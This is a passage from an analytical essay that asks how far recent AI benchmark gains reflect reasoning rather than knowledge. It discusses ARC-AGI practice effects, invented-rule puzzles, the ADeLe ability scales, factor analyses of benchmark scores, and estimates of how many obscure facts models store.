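One argument that the rise reflects better reasoning is that ARC Prize doesn't publish the hidden puzzles, so a model can't have copied the answers from the web. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also deliberately made its hidden games different from the 25 public ones. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

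The gains also seem unlikely to come from more stored facts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 52.9% for its immediate successor, while the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 88.1% to 92.4%. The contrast is less striking than it looks because GPQA had little room left to rise, but knowing more science wouldn't help a model work out which cells to colour in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

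The models' behavior during the games supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted, and ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Astra's notes and programs look much like the work of someone forming a theory and testing it.

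The rival explanation is that models have had a lot of practice at this type of puzzle. A developer can provide that practice without access to the hidden puzzles. It can ask a model to invent similar ones and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful chains of thought, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles would then be new to the model but similar to ones it had practised. ARC Prize says in its paper that it believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

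Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. While solving a puzzle, the model referred in its chain of thought to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC's public material assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the colours. The model had evidently learned the code in training and recognized the puzzles from their format. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC, but weaker evidence that the exposure raised its score, because the code is easy to pick up from public discussions of ARC and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help much in finding a rule.

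Small specialised systems show more directly how far practice can go. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Neither model was trained on encyclopedias, so their scores support Chollet's claim that the puzzles require hardly any facts about the world. They also show that a system can learn this type of puzzle without becoming good at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this worry about Chollet's whole approach, suggesting that the benchmark may measure aptitude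 for one class of puzzle.

Results across the ARC-AGI series also look like shallow generalization, where gains on one benchmark don't carry over to related ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games in the same month. The standard setup's poor memory explains part of the gap, but other models show it too. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.8% on the games. However, unlike the puzzles, the games require exploration and long-term planning, so a model could be good at inferring rules in general and still fail the games.

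Developers could also have practised for ARC-AGI-3 by generating similar games. The foundation's paper warns about this and shows how much human guidance can help on familiar games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside software that researchers at Duke University had designed with a few public games in mind. On a different game, it scored 0% with or without the software. Knowledge of a particular game helps even more. In Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 won every level of the public games and wrote manuals, which the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash used to score 96.4%. If the hidden games leaked, scores on them would mean little. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of this, since it has to send the games to companies' servers to test their models.

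ARC Prize's analysis of Astra reports nothing like the colour code for the games, and neither lookalike games nor a leak would easily explain such precise notes on unfamiliar mechanics. Reasoning therefore probably accounts for more of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 than of the rise on ARC-AGI-2. But that reasoning may follow a practised routine of trying each key, recording what changes, writing down the rules and planning ahead. That routine is procedural knowledge, and a person who has played many video games has it too. ARC Prize argued in March that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, works well only in areas that a model's training has covered and where a program can check the answers.

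The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said the key question is how robustly it can model new situations. Games outside the series offer a little evidence. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ends, though the model could have read a great deal about the first game. A better test would be a new format with no practice material yet. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and the first scores on it should be more informative than later ones.

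### Invented rules and disguised languages

Puzzles with unfamiliar rules can also be written as text. *KOR-Bench* (2024) calls its tasks "knowledge-orthogonal", meaning that success should depend as little as possible on what a model already knows. It gives the model an invented rule to apply. For example, the model might be told that a ◇ b means 2a + 3b and have to work out 4 ◇ 5. It needs ordinary arithmetic to reach the answer, 23, but it can't have learned the meaning of ◇ from anywhere else.

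Giving a model an invented rule tests a different ability from ARC, because the model only has to follow the rule, whereas an ARC player has to discover it. A low score would therefore be more worrying than one on ARC, and a high score less impressive. The rules have also been published, so a model trained after 2024 may have seen them, which weakens the test.

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, require the solver to discover the rules. As *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) explains, a "Rosetta Stone" puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and these contain everything the solver needs. A very easy one might use Swahili:

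| Swahili | Disguised version | English |
|---|---|---|
| ninasoma | gogetire | I am reading |
| unasoma | agetire | you are reading |
| ninapika | gogebole | I am cooking |
| ? | ? | you are cooking |

Comparing the first two lines shows that "ni" at the start means "I" and "u" means "you", so the answer is "unapika". But a model that has read plenty of Swahili can translate the English directly, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had inferred anything.

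LingOly-TOO, a benchmark by Khouja and colleagues, addresses this by changing how such puzzles are spelled. The middle column illustrates the idea by swapping each letter consistently for another. The pattern survives, since "go" now means "I" and "a" means "you", and the answer becomes "agebole". Knowing Swahili no longer helps unless the model first works out the letter swaps. If a model does worse on the respelled version, the difference gives an estimate of how much its knowledge of the language had contributed. The estimate is rough because strange spellings may also be harder for a model to process.

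*Load-Bearing Context* deletes individual examples from a puzzle, rather than disguising them, and records which questions can no longer be solved from the rest. Without the line for "you are reading", nobody could work out from the puzzle how to say "you" in Swahili. A model that still answered "unapika" would have to know some Swahili already or have made a very lucky guess.

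## Splitting scores by ability

Puzzles with invented rules keep outside knowledge out of a test, but most benchmarks aren't designed to do this. Researchers have results from thousands of models on ordinary questions that need both knowledge and reasoning, and they can try to separate the two statistically. One method first rates how much of each ability every question requires. Others look for patterns in the scores that suggest how many separate abilities there are.

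### Rating the questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Five of the scales cover knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding what other people think. The last two cover atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume (how long a competent person would need to answer it), which can make a question harder without requiring more knowledge or better reasoning.

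Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. On the academic knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study. A rubric describes every level and gives three example tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to all the questions. The table shows part of the rating for a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

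| Scale | Level |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 5 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 |
| Atypicality | 3 |
| Volume | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 |

According to these ratings, the question is hard mainly because it requires medical knowledge. Someone good at logic who had never studied medicine would probably get it wrong.

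Five people also rated a sample of the questions and discussed their differences until they agreed. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's fairly well, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where 1 is perfect. Some ratings were oddly far apart. For a question about the results of fertilization, GPT-4o gave applied-science knowledge a 4 and the people gave it a 0, presumably because they counted the question as biology, a natural science.

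No scale separately measures procedural knowledge. The logic scale covers applying "rules, procedures, algorithms or systematic steps", and the formal-sciences scale covers knowing mathematics and computer science. Long division falls partly under each, so a model that has learned a method by rote can get credit for reasoning.

### From ratings to abilities

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of natural science by how often it answers questions correctly at each level of that scale. At level 4, they use only questions rated 4 for natural science and no higher than 4 on any other scale. This excludes the medical question, which is rated 5 for applied science.

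They then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls towards zero as the questions get harder. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

where d is the level of the question, s is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance is exactly one half, so a model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the steepness were 1, it would answer about 79% of level-3 questions, 57% of level-4 questions and 33% of level-5 questions.

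Ability depends much less than an ordinary test score on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for its natural-science curve. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The scores still don't fully separate knowledge from reasoning. A question rated 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both curves. A model that fails it for lack of a fact gets a lower logic score, and a later model that knows the fact gets a higher one even if it reasons no better. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when questions mix several demands, and they found few questions that depend on one ability alone.

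The estimates are also less reliable for strong models. No question has a rating above 5, so the researchers assume that success would fall to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight when fitting the curve. An estimated ability of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on this assumption.

### Familiar questions

The atypicality scale is meant to deal with contamination. A standard textbook exercise gets a low rating, and a question unlikely to appear on the internet or in other tests gets a high one. GPT-4o gave a 5 to a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived from 1980 to 1981, while the human raters gave it a 3.

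The atypicality rating is a guess based on a question's wording, not a search of training data. A question can look unusual and still have a semantic duplicate in the training data, like some of the CodeForces problems that Spiesberger and colleagues examined. Each question also has the same rating for every model, although one model may have trained on it and another may not.

Another problem is that the selection rule for the ability curves leaves out questions that are too unusual for their level but keeps familiar ones. A level 4 logic question with an atypicality of 1 still counts, so a model that has memorized many such questions will seem better at logic than it is.

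Atypicality is more useful for comparing two versions of a test. OMEGA, a collection of mathematics problems, has one set that resembles a model's training examples and another that doesn't. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report that the two sets have almost the same demands except for atypicality. They therefore attribute the lower scores on the second set to its unfamiliarity, not to harder mathematics.

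### Model size and chain of thought

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models. Five were "distilled" models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's output. These were OpenAI's o1-mini and four Qwen models that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how 11 of the 15 did on all the questions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Trained for chain of thought | Correct answers |
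|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | No | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | No | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 | No | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 90 | No | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | No | 68.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | Yes | 35.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 | Yes | 69.8% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | Yes | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | No | 71.3% |
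| OpenAI o1 | Not disclosed | Yes | 84.3% |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than a Llama model 29 times its size, though the two seem to have different strengths. Across the 15 models, knowledge abilities depended mostly on size, with high scores in very large models and lower scores in small and distilled ones. The chain-of-thought models did clearly better in logical and quantitative reasoning, even at 7 billion parameters. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding what other people think, although the last result is based on only about 300 questions.

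This is fairly good evidence that knowledge and reasoning can vary separately, and that two models can reach the same total score with different mixes of the two. It is weaker evidence about what caused the gains. The sample contains no ordinary Qwen models, so we can't tell how much the distilled ones improved on the models they started from. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o1 but hasn't disclosed their sizes or how their training data differed.

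Size also had diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the Llama score by 16 points, but going from 90 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 4. The supplement reports the same flattening for nearly every ability, including those on the knowledge scales. However, stored knowledge tracks parameter count more regularly when it is measured by counting obscure facts.

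All of these models are old. The preprint dates from March 2025, and in a later article the ADeLe Team, which created the scales, acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the team's name for the rated questions. The team has now profiled 21 models, none of them Claude models. On every scale, at least one model has an ability above 5, where there are no questions to test it properly. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that GPT-5 also shows gains over standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want. It doesn't give figures for how much each contributed to GPT-5's overall improvement.

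Level 4 in knowledge may also not be equivalent to level 4 in logic. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to make the scales comparable by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question. They define a question's level as −log_B(p), where p is that share and B is estimated separately for each scale. If B were 10 for knowledge and 4 for logic, one person in 10,000 could answer a typical level-4 knowledge question, compared with one in 256 for a level-4 logic question. A model at level 4 on both would then be much further ahead of people in knowledge than in logic.

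After this adjustment, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. The exact levels are quite uncertain, because the human data came from school tests and a few other samples, and the researchers used a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. The ranking also covers only current AI, so reasoning could still have improved faster from a lower start.

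### Why papers disagree about reasoning

The ratings help explain why some papers report that language models can reason and others that they can't. In the supplement, the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but only 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. GSM8K needs little reasoning on these scales. The easy OlymMATH problems are mostly rated 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and more of the hard ones are rated 4 or 5.

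The model's ability lies close to these levels, where the curve is steepest, so a small increase in difficulty causes a large drop in its score. A researcher could conclude that the model reasons very well by using only GSM8K, or that it hardly reasons at all by using only the hard OlymMATH problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest asking how much a model reasons instead of whether it does.

By these ratings, GPQA requires top-level scientific expertise but only moderate reasoning, mostly around level 3. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge and, if anything, slightly less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues therefore object to developers who present high GPQA scores as evidence of strong reasoning. Wang and colleagues, however, classify GPQA as mainly a reasoning test.

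Even if Zhou and colleagues are right about what GPQA requires, a gain on it could come from better reasoning. Suppose a question needs knowledge at level 5 and logic at level 3, and a model has knowledge at 5.5 and logic at 2.5. The model will probably fail because of its logic, although most people would fail because of the science. If better training raises its logic to 3.5, its score will rise without it learning any new facts. This could explain Olmo 3's 21-point gain over its predecessor, but checking would require measuring both models' abilities as well as the demands of the questions.

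The supplement also disputes *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs but failed with many, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models weren't really reasoning.

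But adding discs mostly makes the task longer. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023 (in general, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1). A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the three-disc puzzle 99% of the time but the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time, even though it reasoned equally well about each move. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume. That seems a better explanation than an absence of reasoning, but it assumes that endurance is separate from reasoning. Someone who thinks good reasoning includes keeping track of a long procedure could still count the collapse as a failure of reasoning.

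### One component behind many scores

Zhou and colleagues decide in advance which abilities to measure. The alternative is to let the scores suggest how many there are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with principal component analysis. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and Greg Burnham wrote the analysis in 2025.)

Principal component analysis summarizes benchmark scores much as overall size summarizes people's body measurements. People with long arms tend to have long legs and large feet, so one number captures much of the difference between them. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

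Epoch AI found that the first component, which it calls "General Capability", captured about half the variance, or spread, in scores. With 20 unrelated benchmarks, one component would capture only around 5%. The component's weights were positive for science, coding and mathematics tests alike, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

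When models' knowledge and reasoning improve at the same time, the two can look like one ability even if they are separate. The invented scores below are for a quiz that tests only stored facts and a set of puzzles that tests only reasoning.

| Model | Year | Fact quiz | Logic puzzles | Logic puzzles, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 30 | 12 | 33 |
| B | 2023 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 49 | 33 | 54 |
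| D | 2025 | 61 | 41 | 12 |
| E | 2026 | 68 | 54 | 41 |

Suppose the developers raise the quiz scores by adding documents to the training data, and the puzzle scores by unrelated work on reinforcement learning. Both scores rise every year, so their correlation is 0.985. With the two tests on the same scale, a single component captures 99% of the variance.

The last column contains the same five puzzle scores in a different order, as if some companies had worked on facts and others on logic. The correlation is now almost zero, and the first component captures only 50% of the variance, the least it can with two tests. The abilities are as separate as before, and only their distribution across the models has changed.

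Epoch AI's result therefore doesn't show how much of AI progress is knowledge and how much is reasoning. The weights don't separate the two either, because a test such as GPQA requires both.

### Two readings of the component

Epoch AI acknowledges a similar ambiguity and describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them.

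The contingent world is close to the view that AI improves because its training data covers more and more tasks. Progress there could continue for a long time, but only while developers keep paying for it. The deep world's single ability might improve recall and reasoning together, as a larger model could, so that world doesn't quite match the opposite view, that all progress is reasoning.

The second component gave high weights to tests in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to some visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham couldn't quite explain this pattern, but a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

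Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because the second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data. But it is the right kind of evidence, because it compares companies with different priorities instead of older models with newer ones. Epoch AI also suggests testing whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general component. But nobody outside the companies knows what a model trained on, so outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for it.

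### The case against letting the scores decide

The ADeLe Team objects to Epoch AI's approach and to factor analysis, a closely related method, because both depend on differences between models. An ability that every model in the sample has, or that none has, explains no differences, so the analysis won't find it. For example, almost all current models can write grammatical English, so grammar wouldn't appear as a component, however much the benchmarks depend on it.

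The results also change with the sample. The team points out that one factor analysis from 2023 found three abilities in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another that year found one, and Epoch AI found two. Human abilities are stable enough for psychologists to build a consistent picture of them over decades, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The team adds that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, so it was less likely to find other abilities.

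These are good objections, but scales fixed in advance have the opposite weakness. They separate knowledge from reasoning by design, so researchers can't use them to find out whether some of the 18 abilities are really the same one.

Zhou and colleagues defend their scales by showing that the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. They report a measure that gives the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guesswork. It averaged 0.84 on the kinds of tasks used to train the predictor, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. (Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but this is probably the same measure, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o, and not the share of correct predictions.)

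So the ratings contain information about what makes questions hard, but they don't show that 18 is the right number of abilities or that knowledge and reasoning are divided correctly. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little for this kind of prediction.

A larger analysis suggests that scores reflect both a general ability and abilities specific to each benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for these abilities, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The best overall had one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Its average error in predicting answers that weren't used to fit it was 0.21, slightly lower than 0.22 for six unrelated factors and 0.23 for a single general factor.

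The general factor rose reliably with model size. Given what Zhou and colleagues found about size, part of the factor may be stored knowledge, but larger models often reason better too. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

### Letting individual questions decide

A third approach also learns the abilities from the results, but it works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) comes from the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo. It builds on item response theory, a method from psychometrics that estimates how hard each question is and how well it distinguishes strong test-takers from weak ones. The multidimensional version allows for several abilities. In its usual form with two, the chance of a correct answer is

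P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, and b is its difficulty. The method finds the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers. This form is compensatory, so it doesn't suit questions like the gas problem.

Ai2 analyzed results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a program that had no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The program found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and found them again when the analysis was repeated from scratch. It also correctly predicted 79% of a model's answers to questions held back from the analysis, compared with 70% for predictions that assumed a model does about equally well on every question in a benchmark.

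BenchMIRT works well for finding tests with misleading labels. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Some of its questions require the model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect reasoning errors rather than bias.

"General reasoning" is a doubtful label for this ability. The ability had a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test that requires a lot of knowledge, but only 0.70 with the MATH benchmark and 0.67 with MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and other story puzzles. It also correlated closely with a test of hazardous knowledge. If it were mainly reasoning, one would expect its correlations with MATH and MuSR to be the highest. The ability seems more likely to combine knowledge and reasoning, because models with more of one usually had more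 of the other.

The choice of benchmarks made this outcome likely. Six were general academic or reasoning tests and ten were safety tests. Ai2 notes that another selection could lead to a different set of abilities. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. A better attempt to separate knowledge from reasoning would include both tests of obscure facts and puzzles that supply their own rules. It would also need many pairs of models like Llama-3.1-405B and the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which have similar total scores but different strengths.

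## Counting obscure facts

A model can't work out by reasoning when Eliot, a town in Maine, was founded. It either has the answer (1810) stored or has to guess. Researchers have used questions like this to estimate how much a model can store, and whether newer models store more than older ones of the same size.

### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with invented people. They generated biographies with random details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models from scratch on that text alone. A model can't infer random details, so the researchers could calculate the least information it must have stored to reproduce them as accurately as it did. With enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two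 answers are equally likely.)

An invented person's birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, since every month is given 28 days and the years span two centuries. Specifying the date takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun take about 31.6 more, for a total of 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 14 billion bits, which is enough for the details of about 294 million such people if it stores nothing else.

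Allen-Zhu and Li think that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This is much less certain than the 2-bit figure. They put those texts at 20.5 billion words, so the comparison holds only if each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, which they believe but did not measure.

The 2-bit figure is also a ceiling, and real models may fall well short of it. In these experiments, a model reached it only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the loss to a factor of 2. So a developer with better data could in principle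 store many more facts in a model of the same size.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Bojie Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes (April 2026, revised July) tests how much real models know, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions but couldn't write many hard ones, presumably because it would have needed to know the answers. The harder tiers draw on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and on the publication records of computer scientists.

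Li assigned questions to tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that could answer it, and Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | First landmark to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
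| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | The research field of Peter Druschel, a computer scientist |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | The research field of Jeffrey Helt, another computer scientist |
| 7 | None | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

The Battle of Hastings looks out of place in tier 3, which suggests that the tiers partly reflect the gaps in these particular models.

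A model's score is its average across the seven tiers. Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public, with the logarithm of their parameter counts. The fitted line is roughly

score = 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions and the score is a percentage. A model with 10 billion parameters should score about 40%, one with 100 billion about 56%, and one with a trillion about 72%. Each doubling in size adds nearly 5 points. Size accounts for 91% of the variance in scores, although the test's design helps here, because Li sorted the questions by the size of model that could answer them.

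Size here means all of a model's weights. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each word. Among these, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used for each word, as one would expect if the score depends more on storage space than on computation. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar with their invented people. An ordinary model stored only about 1.3 times as much as a mixture of the same total size that used 8.8% of its weights at a time.

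### A hidden floor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so Li estimated them from the models' scores. The April version put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the estimate spread quickly on social media.

Two readers on the forum LessWrong, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, re-ran the code and found two main problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. One asked when Oxford University began, which could mean the first evidence of teaching there in 1096 or the royal charter of 1248.

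The other problem was that the April version's code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description. A model's score on a tier could be negative because each wrong answer subtracted a point, to discourage guessing. A small model that got 5% of a tier right and 80% wrong should have scored −75% but scored 0. Small models guess a lot, so the change raised their scores the most and made the line too flat.

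A line that is too flat overestimates the size of models that score above those of known size. With the floor, a tenfold increase in size went with 14.7 more points, and after both corrections it went with about 28. If a closed model scores 20 points above a model of known size, its estimated size is 23 times that model's using the first slope (10^(20/14.7)) and about 5 times using the second.

The corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, but the two readers didn't much trust that number either, because they took the drop as a sign that the method is unreliable. Li has since removed the penalty for wrong answers and 89 faulty questions, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Three ways of scoring a largely unchanged set of questions have given estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters.

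Refusals also distort the estimates. When wrong answers aren't penalized, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so refusals make a model appear to store less knowledge than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 51.1%. If taken literally, the scores would also mean that Claude Opus shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes this apparent drop in size to more frequent refusals.

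### The densing law

Li's other main finding, about change over time, appears to conflict with a well-known trend. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied how much ability developers get from each parameter. They trained six small reference models and used these and some existing open models to draw a curve of benchmark scores against size. To rate any other model, they found the size at which the curve reaches that model's score and divided it by the model's actual size. They call this ratio "capability density". A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would has a density of 3.

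The highest density among 29 open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, with about a third of the parameters. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the published version of the study covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

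The exact rate is somewhat uncertain. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the curve has to extend to much larger models. The curve assumes that reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a small model's density without any new technique by training it on ten times as much text. The five benchmarks were also public, and one of them, MBPP, has duplicates throughout Olmo 3's training data.

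Still, small models have clearly become much better at standard benchmarks. Li checked whether they had also become better at recalling obscure facts, by adding the release date to the regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

Here β₂ is the monthly gain among models of the same size. If knowledge of obscure facts followed the densing law, these models would gain as much every 3.5 months as they would from doubling in size, so β₂ would be about 1.29 points a month.

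β₂ was −0.10 points a month in the April version, which used 96 open models, and +0.13 in the revised version, which used 100 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33). Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and both are far below 1.29. The LessWrong check confirmed the April result with and without the floor, with adjustments for each developer and model family, and without the landmark models.

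However, the result leaves room for slow improvement. At 0.13 points a month, a model would gain about 4 points over the roughly 32 months the revised sample covers, as much as it would from nearly doubling in size. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to a fivefold increase in size. If the densing law had held throughout, the gain would have been equivalent to an increase of about 600-fold.

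Rising refusal rates could also hide some improvement. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that better data could have improved the recall of rare facts considerably, so the storage limit alone doesn't explain why the trend is so flat. Perhaps developers have had little reason to pursue such facts.

Li says the result falsifies the densing law, which seems too strong. Xiao and colleagues didn't test obscure facts, and their law describes the best models at each date, while Li's regression describes the average. A fairer conclusion is that the law doesn't extend to this kind of knowledge.

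### The same size, a higher score

Li also estimated the monthly gain at a fixed size on four standard benchmarks, using the scores that developers had published.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.82 |
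| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |

The last row amounts to 24 points a year with no increase in model size. This is some of the best evidence that recent gains on GPQA didn't come simply from storing more facts of every kind. The contrast with SimpleQA is useful because that benchmark is also public, so developers could try to improve on it too. But the comparison uses only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish.

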